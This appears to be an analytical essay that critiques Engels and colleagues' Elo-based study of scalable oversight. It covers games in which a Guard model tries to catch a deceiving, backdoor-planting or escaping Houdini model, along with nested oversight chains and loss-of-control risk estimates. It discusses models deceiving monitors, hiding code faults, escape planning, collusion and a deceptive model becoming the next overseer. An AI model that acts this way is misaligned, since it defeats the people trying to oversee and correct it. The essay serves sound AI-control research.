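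Counting-to-21, a game with a known solution, served as a check on the Double ReLU. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can add enough to make five and reach the next of these numbers, and finally 21. The first player can therefore always win by opening with "1". Each language model read the rules and wrote a program to play, and the programs played each other.

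The ratings had the predicted shape, with a low plateau, a rise, and a high plateau once models had found the winning strategy. Among the strongest models, ratings were consistently higher for the player who moves first, as the game's solution implies. The fit was worse among weaker models, and Engels and colleagues suggest that these models' Arena ratings may reflect people's preferences about answers more than intelligence. The result supports using the Double ReLU for games with a perfect strategy that some tested models can find. It gives much less support for using it to model oversight, because nobody knows whether there is a best possible way to catch a deceiver, or how capable a model must be to find it.

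### Which ratings rise in the four games

The four oversight games produced different patterns, and the projections depend mostly on these differences.

| Game | Guard | Houdini | Guard's rating as general Elo rises | Houdini's rating as general Elo rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers | One hidden Mafia member | Rises, more steeply | Rises |
| Debate | The judge | The debaters | Rises | Flat |
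| Backdoor Code | A code reviewer | A model that hides a fault in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | A monitor | An AI trying to escape | Rises | Roughly flat |

In the party game Mafia, the villagers don't know which player is the Mafia member. Each night that player eliminates someone, and each day everyone talks and votes to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member, who wins by surviving until the two sides are equal in number. Both sides' Elo ratings rise roughly linearly with general ability. The line for the villagers (the Guards) is steeper, so extra general ability helped detection more than deception. Engels and colleagues tested only this configuration of players and warn that others could scale differently.

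The debate game follows the set-up of Kenton and colleagues. The Houdinis are the debaters, and they win when the judge picks the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues expected the flat Houdini line they found, since the debaters argue both sides and a better arguer strengthens the true answer as well as the false one. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, which would appear as a falling Houdini line on this scale. Where the fitted slope is slightly negative, Engels and colleagues set it to zero before making projections.

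The rising Guard line is harder to interpret. The main Debate results use TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A more capable judge is more likely to know the answer before anyone argues, so part of the slope probably reflects knowledge and would be there without a debate. The pattern was similar on QuALITY, which asks about long stories, and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems. Outside knowledge should matter much less on those two, so it's unlikely to explain the whole slope. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither role's rating changed much.

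Backdoor Code tests whether a reviewer, the Guard, can catch a fault that another model, the Houdini, has deliberately hidden in a program. Guards have the advantage among the tested models, and even the strongest Houdinis don't significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. But the Houdini line is much steeper than the Guard line. In a blog post about the work, Engels and colleagues point out that a future model could therefore be better as Houdini than as Guard, if neither line levels off first.

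The Houdini line is steep mainly because of programming skill: stronger models produced more backdoors that worked, but the working backdoors weren't any better hidden. Once every backdoor works, the line would keep rising only if models also got better at concealment, and the experiment found no sign that they do. This makes the line a doubtful guide to stronger models. It could overestimate their success, or underestimate it, since a model far above this range might learn to hide its work.

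Wargames is a role-play about a fictional company, OpenMind, that is close to building a human-level AI. One model plays the company's AI and tries to escape, another plays its monitor, and a third, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, is the narrator. In each of five simulated months, both players submit five actions and the narrator decides what happens. At the end, it rules on whether the AI escaped. Engels and colleagues ran 50 games for each pair of models and left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused to play.

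They describe the Houdini line here as mostly constant. Their blog post instead describes both ratings as rising, with the Houdini line less steep and its fit much less clean. The difference matters because a zero slope and a small positive slope give very different predictions at large capability gaps.

Engels and colleagues suggest that all the models use much the same strategies, which would explain why stronger Houdinis don't win more. They scored the transcripts for eight strategies and found similar profiles across models. They also tried limiting the number of actions and telling the Narrator to be strict, but this did little to make the Houdini line rise. The Narrator may be part of the explanation. It comes from the upper end of the tested range and has to understand a plan to reward it, so a Houdini may gain nothing from a plan that is too good for the Narrator to appreciate. In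 12% of transcripts, the human the AI tries to manipulate is the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, which suggests that the Narrator's habits also shape the games.

### What the gap does to a single step of oversight

Once both lines are straight, a little algebra gives the Guard's chances. Write the Guard's rating as *a*_G + *m*_G·*x*, where *x* is its general Elo, *a*_G the intercept and *m*_G the slope. The Houdini is stronger by a gap Δ, so its general Elo is *x* + Δ and its rating is *a*_H + *m*_H·(*x* + Δ). Subtracting one from the other gives the Guard's lead:

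lead = (*a*_G − *a*_H) + (*m*_G − *m*_H)·*x* − *m*_H·Δ

The probability that the Guard wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−lead/400)). A negative lead is a deficit.

The lead depends on the Guard's own level as well as the gap. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the study as modelling oversight success "as a function of the capability gap", but this is true only if the two slopes are equal, which makes the middle term zero. As both models improve with the gap held fixed, oversight becomes easier if the Guard's slope is greater and harder if the Houdini's slope is greater.

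In each of these three invented games, the Guard and the Houdini both have a general Elo of 1200, and the Guard has a 100-point lead.

| Guard's slope | Houdini's slope | Guard at 1200, Houdini at 1300 | Guard at 1200, Houdini at 1600 | Guard at 1400, Houdini at 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57% | 36% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 56% | 31% | 41% |

The games look similar at a gap of 100 with the Guard at 1200, but they differ once the gap or the level changes. In the game with a flat Houdini line, a gap of 400 is no worse for the Guard than a gap of 100. In the game with a steep Houdini line, a gap of 100 favours the Guard at a level of 1200 but the Houdini at a level of 1400.

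Going by the paper's description, Debate and Wargames resemble the flat case, while Backdoor Code resembles the steep one. In Mafia, both lines rise but the Guard's rises faster, so a larger gap still hurts the Guard, but raising both players' capability equally helps it.

The result that a larger gap costs nothing holds only if the gap grows because the Houdini gets stronger. Suppose the Houdini stays at a general Elo of *y* and the Guard gets weaker. The lead is then

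lead = (*a*_G − *a*_H) + (*m*_G − *m*_H)·*y* − *m*_G·Δ

and each extra point of gap costs the Guard *m*_G rating points. In Debate, replacing the debaters with stronger ones leaves the predicted accuracy unchanged, but replacing the judge with a weaker one lowers it. An experimenter who widens the gap by choosing weaker judges will therefore measure a different slope from one who uses stronger debaters, even if the model is exactly right. The case people worry about most is a fixed, trusted overseer and an overseen system that keeps improving. There the important number is the Houdini's slope, so the optimistic reading of Debate depends on that line staying flat at levels above any tested debater.

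Engels and colleagues conclude from their fits that a good oversight game should have a higher intercept for Guards than for Houdinis, a steep Guard line and a shallow Houdini line. The design rule about slopes follows from the formula, but the one about intercepts needs a reference point because the zero of the Arena scale is arbitrary. If every general Elo were 1,000 points higher and the slopes differed by 0.5, the difference between the intercepts would change by 500 points without any change in the games. It is more useful to compare the two roles' ratings at the general Elo of a tested model.

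### Testing the win-rate formula

The lines predict ratings, which the Elo formula converts into win rates. Even if the lines are right, the formula may be wrong, since it is one of several S-shaped curves that could be used for this conversion. Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess, originally assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of 200·√2, or about 283 points, and the weaker player wins whenever they perform better in that game.

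| Guard's deficit in domain Elo | Win rate, logistic formula | Win rate, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 36.0% | 36.2% |
| 200 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 800 | 0.99% | 0.23% |
| 1,200 | 0.10% | 0.001% |

Up to a deficit of 200 points, no realistic experiment could tell the logistic and normal curves apart. At 400 points they differ by just over one percentage point, and researchers would need about 4,000 games between one Guard and one Houdini to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Wargames has 50 games per pair. At 800 points, the logistic curve gives the Guard a 1% chance of winning and the normal curve gives it 0.23%. The choice of curve makes little practical difference there, because the overseer is failing either way.

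The choice of formula matters much more when the Guard is far ahead and a developer wants to know how rarely it fails. Engels and colleagues motivate their work with American safety standards, such as a limit of one fatality in 100,000 hours of flight. Suppose a developer wanted the Houdini to win only one game in 100,000. The Guard would need a lead of 2,000 points under the logistic formula, but only about 1,200 under the normal curve. Results from evenly matched players can't show which formula is right, so claims about very rare failures need tests in which some of those failures occur.

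The formula also treats skill in a role as a single quantity. This can fail in *intransitive* games, where A beating B and B beating C does not make A likely to beat C. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an Elo fit gives all three moves the same rating and predicts 50% for games whose outcome is certain. Oversight could have a similar problem. One Guard might notice inconsistent stories and another flattery, while one Houdini tells inconsistent stories and another flatters. If each Guard catches the Houdini whose tactic it notices 90% of the time and the other Houdini 10% of the time, all four get equal ratings, and every predicted win rate is wrong by 40 percentage points.

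Within the measured range, the Elo model is easy to check by comparing each win rate in the full table with the prediction from the two ratings. At 50 games per pair, chance produces errors of about 7 percentage points, so a 40-point error would be obvious. But the check covers only pairs that have played. A new model could use a style of deception that its rating doesn't capture, and the existing Guards' ratings would then poorly predict how they do against it.

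Evidence from other games suggests that a single rating hides a good deal of variation between types of game. *SocialGym* (2026) tests language models' social intelligence in multiplayer games and rates ten models on 18 competitive games. The models rank differently when each type of game is rated separately. In games with a simple table of payoffs, Gemma3-4B came second and the larger Gemma3-12B came last, 166 points behind. GPT-4o was rated 1024 both in games with complete information and in games with hidden states, but 1115 in games with hidden roles. By contrast, Qwen3-1.7B was rated 102 points lower in hidden-role games than in complete-information games.

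These results don't show any intransitive cycles within one game, and Engels and colleagues already allow for differences between games by fitting separate ratings to each. The results are a bigger problem for the horizontal axis, general Elo. If the order of models changes this much from one kind of game to another, two models with the same general Elo can have quite different skill at Mafia, which is itself a hidden-role game. Ratings in *SocialGym* also spread out with the length of play, with a standard deviation of 26 points in single-round games, 53 in games with a fixed number of rounds and 89 in open-ended ones. Those games differ in other ways too, but a slope from a five-month role-play may well be too shallow for an overseer that must watch a system for much longer.

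The Elo formula also fits Debate imperfectly. It takes the judge's win rate towards zero as the judge's rating deficit grows, but a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. A deficit of 200 points would mean 24% accuracy, which only a misled judge would have. Judges could be misled on questions built around misconceptions, where the false side may be easier to argue, and Engels and colleagues list such a bias among the limitations of their Debate game. But below a certain level, ignorant and misled judges would follow different curves, and the Elo formula describes only the misled judge's.

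A common remedy is to fit a curve with a floor, such as 50% plus half of the logistic value. With the floor, a judge with 75% accuracy knows the answer half the time and guesses otherwise, whereas under the plain Elo formula the same judge has a 191-point lead. The two versions can fit the same results from strong judges but predict different accuracy for weaker ones. The version with the floor never predicts accuracy below 50%, however weak the judge. That looks more reassuring but is no more useful, because a verdict that is right half the time carries no information.

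### The scale of general ability

Even a perfect formula needs a good measure of general ability, and Engels and colleagues call Chatbot Arena an imperfect but reasonable one. They cite Singh and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best result. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so this practice inflates the ratings of the companies that use it most. Arena voters also reward qualities such as tone and formatting, which have little to do with catching a saboteur.

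The harm this does depends on the kind of error. The 14 general Elos have a standard deviation of about 78 points. If each rating missed the model's true ability by a random error of typically 30 points, a fitted line would be about 15% too shallow. Both roles' lines would flatten by the same proportion, so a flat line would still look flat, and the steeper of two lines would still look steeper. An error that grows with the rating is more harmful. If companies tune their best models to please voters, those models' general Elos are inflated, and a domain rating that keeps rising in step with ability appears to level off at the top of the scale.

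Arena ratings also depend on human oversight, since they come from people judging answers. A voter who can't tell which of two answers is correct has to choose on some other basis. When models are well beyond their voters' expertise, differences in rating may shrink or come to reflect style, even as the models' abilities move further apart. The ratings would then become an unreliable measure of the capability gap at roughly the point where the gap becomes hard to oversee.

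The general Elos of the tested models run from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for the then-latest version of ChatGPT-4o, so the widest gap between any two models is 274 points. At that gap, the Elo formula implies that Arena voters prefer the stronger model about 83% of the time. Of the 91 pairings in which the Houdini has the higher general Elo, 53 have a gap of less than 100 points and only eight have a gap of 200 or more. Engels and colleagues project success rates at a gap of 400, which is 126 points wider than any they tested.

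The models are also unevenly spread, with 11 of the 14 between 1103 and 1271 and only ChatGPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash above 1300. Points far from the average have the most influence on a fitted line, and by the usual measure these three models supply more than half of the information about its slope. If they are unusual in some way unrelated to general ability, such as how readily they play a deceiver when asked, the slope will reflect that too.

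This is one reason prompted deception is a serious limitation here. Engels and colleagues explain that they couldn't train models to deceive across the whole range, because many of the models are proprietary and outsiders can't retrain them. They warn that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. If it understates the stronger models more, the real Houdini lines are steeper than the measured ones, and the flat lines in Debate and Wargames are the results most exposed to this error. They also caution that the debaters might collude against the judge instead of opposing each other, that planning an escape in a role-play is very different from carrying one out, and that the backdoors were simpler than real attacks.

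They therefore present the slopes as an illustration of a method, and leave open whether scalable oversight will work in practice. They advise developers to follow the same procedure to measure the slopes and intercepts for the oversight techniques they plan to use.

Nobody seems to have published a re-fit of the four games with newer models, so the fitted lines still describe models available by April 2025, the strongest of which had a general Elo of 1377.

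## Nested oversight: splitting a large gap into small steps

If a Guard does worse as the Houdini pulls ahead, one response is to keep the gap small. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger model oversees one slightly stronger still, and so on up to the system that people want to control. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight* (NSO) and use the lines from their four games to calculate how often it would work. Their experiments cover only single steps, so every success rate they give for a chain is a projection.

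### The chain and its success rate

The general gap, Δ_gen, is the difference in general Elo between the starting Guard and the target, the Houdini at the end of the chain. The domain gap, Δ_dom, is the target's rating as Houdini minus the starting Guard's rating as Guard. With *n* steps, each Guard faces a Houdini whose general Elo is Δ_gen/*n* above its own. The Houdini in one step becomes the Guard in the next, so its rating then comes from the Guard line instead of the Houdini line.

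At step *j*, the Guard's deficit in domain Elo is

deficit = Δ_dom − *m*_H·Δ_gen + *j*·*m*_H·Δ_gen/*n* − (*j* − 1)·*m*_G·Δ_gen/*n*

where *m*_G and *m*_H are again the slopes of the Guard and Houdini lines. The usual Elo formula turns each deficit into a win rate, and because every step has to succeed, the chain's success rate is the product of the *n* win rates. When both slopes are 1, the deficit is the same at every step and the product simplifies to

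*p*(*n*) = (1 + 10^((Δ_dom − Δ_gen + Δ_gen/*n*)/400))^(−*n*)

Take a hypothetical game with both slopes at 1, a general gap of 500 and a domain gap of 100. Between two models of equal general ability, the Guard leads by 400 points and wins 91% of the time. But the target is 500 points more capable than the starting Guard, so the Guard would be 100 points behind if it oversaw the target directly.

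| Steps | General Elo gap per step | Guard's lead at each step | Win rate at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | −100 | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 250 | 150 | 70.3% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 167 | 233 | 79.3% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 125 | 275 | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 84.9% | 44.1% |
| 10 | 50 | 350 | 88.2% | 28.6% |

Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard, but the Guard has to win more games. The win rate at a single step cannot exceed 91%, the rate at a gap of zero, so adding a tenth step hurts far more than it helps. Three steps work best, though two are only 0.4 points worse, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty from fitting a slope to 14 models.

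Suppose the last of the three Houdinis is 200 points better at the game than its line predicts. The Guard's lead at that step falls from 233 points to 33, its win rate falls from 79% to 55%, and the chain's success rate falls from 49.9% to 34%. The first two steps still go as predicted, so a team that had checked its model only at those steps would have no sign that the third prediction was wrong. The chain still does better than a single step against the same target, which would succeed only 15% of the time, down from 36%.

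### How many steps are best

Engels and colleagues searched numerically for the best *n* between 1 and 20 over a wide range of gaps. Where the game strongly favours Guards, splitting the gap raises the Guard's chance of winning in some regions from about 5% to about 95% (natural log-odds of −3 to 3).

They also derived what happens at the extremes when both slopes are 1. As the game becomes very easy for Guards, the best number of steps approaches

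*n** = Δ_gen · ln(10) / 400

For a general gap of 1,500, the formula gives 8.63 steps, and the paper's numerical search found 9. The formula implies a best step size of 400/ln(10), or about 174 points of general Elo, regardless of the chain's length. It even works fairly well for the invented game above, where it gives 2.9 steps.

At the other extreme, where the Houdini has the advantage between models of equal general ability, one step is best. This means the trusted Guard oversees the target directly, with no nesting. Suppose the Houdini's advantage is 200 points and the general gap is again 500. A single step succeeds only 1.7% of the time. Two steps succeed 7.0% of the time each, so the chain succeeds 0.5% of the time. Splitting the gap makes each game easier, but the Guard is still more likely to lose each one, and a single loss makes the chain fail.

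With slopes of 1, the boundary lies where the Guard and the Houdini are evenly matched at equal general ability (Δ_dom = Δ_gen). One step is also best on the boundary itself. When the slopes differ, Engels and colleagues found that the boundary follows the average of the two slopes. The Guard's lead over an equally capable Houdini then changes along the chain, and the boundary is roughly where that lead averages zero.

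The search also found that, with the domain gap fixed, oversight gets easier as the general gap grows. But keeping the domain gap fixed while moving the target further away means switching to a different game, one in which Houdinis at the starting Guard's level are weaker. Within a single game, a stronger target raises both gaps. In the invented game above, moving the target from 500 to 1,000 points ahead lowers the best achievable success rate from 49.9% to about 25%, with five steps.

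Plateaus also change which chain of steps is best. If the starting Guard is already as good at the game as any model can be, promoting a smarter Guard gains nothing and one step is best. If the target is on the upper plateau of the Houdini line, the model predicts that it plays no better than any weaker Houdini on the plateau. The best chain then climbs only to the edge of the plateau and jumps to the target in the last step, however far away it is. The calculation adds no penalty for the extra distance, but this relies on the plateau extending as far as the target, and researchers may never have tested models that far along it.

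### Projected rates for the four games

Engels and colleagues put the fitted lines for their four games into this calculation, with no plateaus, and report the success rate of the best chain at a general gap of 400.

| Game | Projected success at a general gap of 400 | How the best number of steps changes as the gap grows |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Rises |
| Debate | 51.7% | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Two in a middle range, then one |
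| Wargames | 9.4% | Rises |

A chain across 400 points must extend beyond the measured range. Even if it starts from the weakest tested model, at 1103, it ends at 1503, well above the strongest tested model, at 1377. A chain that starts from a model anyone would choose as a trusted overseer ends much further above that range. The rates also fall as the target gets stronger.

Backdoor Code has its middle range because the Guard starts out ahead but the Houdini line is steeper. At low general Elo, splitting the gap takes advantage of the Guard's lead. At higher general Elo, the Houdini leads, and nesting only adds more ways for oversight to fail.

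Debate's 51.7% is the highest result, but it is barely better than guessing, and Engels and colleagues note that the Debate curve settles at around 50%. If the debaters' line is exactly flat, as the paper describes it, a single step is always optimal in the model. The predicted accuracy is then the same at every gap and depends on the starting judge's accuracy.

They add that random players almost never win the other three games, which can't be right for Mafia. With five villagers and one Mafia member, a village that voted players out at random would win 37.5% of games if play opens with a day and 46.7% if it opens with a night. Two such steps in a row would succeed 14% to 22% of the time, which is no worse than the 13.5% projected for the best chain. Without a chance baseline for each game, it's hard to say how much of any of these rates reflects skill at oversight.

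### From success rates to the risk of losing control

Engels and colleagues hope eventually to use rates like these to estimate the probability that people lose control of a powerful AI system, which they call the *Compton constant*. The name comes from a story, which they describe as apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test only after he and his colleagues put the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. Public estimates of the probability for AI run from negligible (Yann LeCun) to 10–20% (Dario Amodei) and higher, and a calculation from measured slopes would at least make the disagreement more specific.

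They don't offer the four games as that calculation. They want researchers to repeat the procedure on more realistic settings, such as training with human feedback, and use the best chain's result there. The risk would be the chain's failure rate, one minus its success rate. (The paper equates the risk with the win probability itself, but this must be a slip, since its next formula treats a higher value as worse.)

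That next formula covers repeated attempts. If developers go through a nested chain at regular intervals τ, and any failure means permanent loss of control, the probability of still being in control after a time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = (1 − *p*_c)^(*t*/τ)

where *p*_c is the Compton constant. The *control half-life* is the time at which this probability reaches one half:

*t*_½ = τ · ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*_c)

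If a developer runs such a chain every six months, a failure rate of 1% gives a half-life of about 34 years, and 10% gives a little over three years. At 90%, close to the projected failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames, the half-life is less than two months. Engels and colleagues think that policy could help by lengthening τ, because under the formula, running chains half as often doubles the half-life, although each chain is just as likely to fail.

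The half-life calculation treats *p*_c as constant, but the paper's curves show success falling as the target gets stronger. If each new chain has to reach a more capable system from the same starting Guard, the half-life calculated today is too long.

The results also fall far short of the safety standards that inspired the project. Engels and colleagues cite a US limit on nuclear reactor core damage of less than one event per 10,000 years of operation. To match that rate, each step in a three-step chain would need to fail less than once in 30,000 attempts. Under the Elo formula, that takes a lead of about 1,790 points, compared with the Guard's 233-point lead in the invented game.

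### Whether small steps avoid the need to extrapolate

The headline rates are clearly projections, but a chain may seem to offer a way around projecting at all. Researchers can't test a Guard against a Houdini 400 points above it when no such Houdini exists, but they can test gaps of 100 points today, and a chain uses only small gaps. Engels and colleagues note that Shah and colleagues, in a 2025 framework for the safety of artificial general intelligence, call this kind of process *bootstrapping* and consider it an important form of monitoring. For small steps to remove the need for extrapolation, four things have to be true:

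- Each Guard faces a Houdini only a little stronger than itself.
- A win rate measured at one level of capability holds at the next.
- A Guard's win makes the overseen model trustworthy enough to be the next Guard.
- The steps fail independently, so that their win rates can be multiplied.

Today's models are close enough in strength to keep the gaps small. No model on the list that Engels and colleagues tested is more than 46 points above its nearest weaker neighbour. Even Google's six models on their own, which range from 1131 to 1356, have no gap wider than 61 points. Above the strongest model, though, the size of the next step depends on what developers build, and their next model may be more than 50 points higher. They could train intermediate models to fill the gap, at some expense.

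A small gap in general Elo can correspond to a larger one in the game. Engels and colleagues ran their numerical search with slopes of up to 3, and at a Houdini slope of 3, a 50-point step in general Elo adds 150 points of skill at evading the Guard. Smaller steps stay further inside the range of tested gaps, but they can also lower the predicted success rate, so a developer has to trade one against the other. In the invented game, ten steps of 50 points succeed 28.6% of the time, while three steps of 167 points succeed 49.9% of the time.

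### Carrying a win rate up to the next level

A small gap can occur at any capability level. A win rate measured at a given gap among today's models holds at the same gap for their successors only if the Guard's and the Houdini's slopes are equal. Otherwise, the win rate changes at every step.

In the previous section's invented game with a steep Houdini line, if the first Guard has a general Elo of 1200, four steps of 100 points have win rates of 56%, 49%, 41% and 35%. The whole chain succeeds 4% of the time, compared with 31% for a single step of 400 points. The win rate falls at each step even though the gaps are all the same size, and a measurement at the first step would have looked mildly encouraging.

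The best reason to prefer a chain depends on *approximate continuity*, the assumption that AI capabilities rise without large, sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research effort. If this assumption holds, a developer can measure each step as soon as the next model exists, compare the result with the prediction, and correct the fitted lines before relying on them again. The developer then projects only one step ahead at a time, instead of 400 points ahead from a single fit.

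Small changes at each step can add up. Suppose a ten-step chain starts with the Guard 350 points ahead, and the lead shrinks by 40 points per step because the lines are slightly wrong. The Guard's win rates are then 88%, 86%, 83%, 79%, 75%, 70%, 65%, 60%, 54% and 49%. Consecutive rates differ by at most 6 percentage points. With 50 games per pair, as in Wargames, chance alone moves the difference between two measured rates by around 8 percentage points, so each step looks much like the one before. A team would notice the decline only by comparing each new result with the first few.

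A smooth increase in general capability also doesn't guarantee a smooth change in game performance. The Double ReLU curve has no jumps, but its slope changes abruptly at the corners, so game performance can respond differently to general capability just before and just after a corner.

### From a won game to a trusted model

The calculation assumes that a Guard's win makes the Houdini fit to be the next Guard, but a win in the games means something else. In Backdoor Code, the Guard wins by catching the Houdini hiding a fault in a program, or because the Houdini failed to produce a working fault. Catching a model in sabotage is a good reason to distrust it, and nobody would promote it to oversee the next model without first changing it and checking that the change had worked.

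Engels and colleagues describe nesting as using trusted models to *align* stronger ones, which would include changing the stronger model's behavior, for example by training it on the overseer's verdicts. But their games measure only whether the Guard wins a match, not whether anything the Guard does afterwards makes the Houdini better behaved. The experiments therefore provide no evidence for or against the assumption that a good win rate leads to a trustworthy successor.

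The formula also allows only one game per step, whereas a real overseer would see thousands of outputs. A step could instead consist of ten games, each with the 79.3% win rate from the three-step chain. If the overseen model needs to get past the Guard only once to do lasting harm, the Guard has to win all ten games, and the step succeeds 10% of the time. If catching the model once is enough for the developer to stop and fix it, and nothing irreversible happens first, the step almost always succeeds. Which case applies depends on how much damage a single missed attempt can do, and that probably grows with capability.

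A failure of trust may also be hard to see from inside the chain. If a Houdini wins by deceiving the Guard, the Guard reports that everything went well, and the deceptive model becomes the next overseer. The Guard ratings no longer apply from then on, because they were measured on models that were told to catch the Houdini and tried to. The calculation counts this as a failed chain, but a developer who sees only the Guard's reports would have no reason to think it had failed.

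### Whether the steps fail independently

Multiplying the win rates is correct only if success at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. Engels and colleagues list this independence assumption among their limitations and note that dependence between real steps could compound errors or reduce them.

Each step in the three-step chain succeeds 79.3% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole chain succeeds 49.9% of the time. That figure rises to 79.3% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and falls to 38% if no two steps ever fail in the same run. The win rates alone are consistent with any value in that range.

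Steps could tend to succeed together because the models share a strength, such as training that makes them easy to read. Multiplying the steps' success rates would then underestimate the chance that the whole chain succeeds. Dependence is harmful when a step nominally succeeds but leaves a flaw behind. For example, a model that passes with a slight weakness for flattery becomes a Guard with that weakness, which the next Houdini may exploit. That Guard would then win less often than the fitted line predicts, because the line comes from models that didn't go through the chain. Testing this requires running a chain of at least two steps, with training in between, and comparing the second Guard with an ordinary model of the same general Elo.

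The half-life formula also assumes independence, in this case between whole chains. Suppose a method of oversight is equally likely to fail 20% of the time or never. The average risk is 10%, and the formula gives a 12% chance of remaining in control after 20 chains. The actual chance is 51%, because in half the cases the method never fails. A single risk figure doesn't show whether each chain has its own independent chance of failing or whether the uncertainty is about the method itself, which all the chains share.

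### The step that nobody can rehearse

Bootstrapping lets developers learn from each step before they take the next. This helps as long as they can try again after a failed step. Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to align superhuman AI, argued in May 2026 that at some point they won't be able to. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* he writes that "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence". Any theory of how to survive such a system has to come from experiments on weaker systems, whose failures people survived.

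He accepts that those experiments teach something. His example is NASA's Mars Observer, which was lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Its engineers knew the relevant physics, had learned from earlier probes, and had run tests under conditions meant to resemble space. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions for that long. Earlier experience got the probe most of the way to Mars, but in his view it had not taught the engineers enough.

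Several of his points apply to nested oversight. One is that a large undertaking can allow only one attempt even though most of its parts allow many. A startup can redesign a shoe many times, but it usually gets only one chance to succeed before its money runs out. If nineteen of a chain's twenty steps can be repeated, the chain still depends on the one that can't. He also argues that gradual progress does not by itself provide protection. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes one battalion after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between battalions.

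Yudkowsky's strongest objection to small steps is that an AI system's incentives can change at the critical step. A weaker system that reasons correctly will conclude that it can't overpower its overseers, but a stronger one may conclude that it can. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion. The person is no cleverer when trusted with the billion, but has a new reason to steal. Two models 50 points apart on the Arena scale could lie on either side of that threshold, so a small gap in capability doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. A Guard's win rate against models that had nothing to gain from a serious attempt would then overestimate its chances against the first model that has something to gain.

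*Irretrievability* gives no figure for how large the change would be. In the comments, one reader collected earlier statements by Paul Christiano, Joe Carlsmith and others who expect to learn a good deal from non-critical failures. Another replied that the disagreement has to be about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over, and that nothing in the post settles this. The objection seems right to me as far as the examples go.

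Mars Observer and the fall of France show that well-prepared projects can fail at the first real attempt. But many other space probes reached their destinations, and we can't use cases like these to predict whether a win rate of 79% would fall to 75% or to 5%.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018, is on the more hopeful side of this dispute. 80,000 Hours introduces him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published the text of a 90-minute debate between Irving and Yudkowsky, held at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky opened by claiming that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

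Irving is optimistic about the problem even though he doesn't expect the trend to continue unchanged. In an interview with Tom Reed recorded in June 2026, he said he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, a win rate measured below human level is weak evidence about the steps that cross that level, however small they are. Yudkowsky also expects conditions to change near the top of the chain, but he and Irving disagree about whether people can solve the problem anyway.

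## What can justify a projection beyond the measured range

Anyone who extends a fitted oversight curve faces a smaller version of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Irving. They might defend the extension by arguing that the curve fits the data well, that the process behind the data will stay the same, that a proof covers every capability gap, or that similar projections have come true before.

### How well the curve fits

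Even if a straight line is the right curve, it becomes less certain the further it runs beyond the points that determine it. Take the 14 models that Engels and colleagues tested, plot their ratings in one game against their Arena ratings, and fit a line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. If the points scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the fitted line at an Arena rating of *x* is

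SE(*x*) = *s* · √(1/14 + (*x* − 1227)²/84,900)

Here 1227 is the average Arena rating of the 14 models and 84,900 is the sum of their squared deviations from that average. The last column of the table uses an invented scatter of 50 domain Elo points.

| Position on the line | Arena rating | Standard error, in units of *s* | Standard error if *s* is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the tested models | 1227 | 0.27 | 13 |
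| Strongest tested model | 1377 | 0.58 | 29 |
| 100 points above it | 1477 | 0.90 | 45 |
| 400 points above it | 1777 | 1.9 | 95 |

Suppose the line predicts that a Houdini at 1777 will be as good at the game as a certain Guard. The 95% interval around that prediction extends about 208 points either way, so the Guard's win rate could be anywhere from 23% to 77%. That range leaves out the uncertainty in the Guard's own rating and the scatter of individual models around the line. Including the scatter raises the standard error for a new model from 1.9 to 2.15 times *s*.

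Debate has slightly less data because Engels and colleagues left out Gemini Pro after the service they were using dropped the model. Without Gemini Pro, the standard error at 1777 is 2.0 times *s*. They also used only 20 questions from each dataset. A quirk of those questions affects every judge's rating, so testing more models on the same questions would not average it out.

All of this assumes that the true relationship is a straight line, and the data support that assumption much less beyond 1377 than below it. A straight line and one that follows it up to an Arena rating of 1400 and then goes flat give identical predictions for all 14 points, because no tested model is that strong. The two curves therefore have the same likelihood, but with a slope of 0.5 they are almost 190 points apart at 1777. The Akaike criterion favors the straight line by exactly two points, which is the penalty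 for the plateau's extra parameter. The margin would be the same if the plateau began at 1500 or 3000, so it isn't evidence that plateaus are rare.

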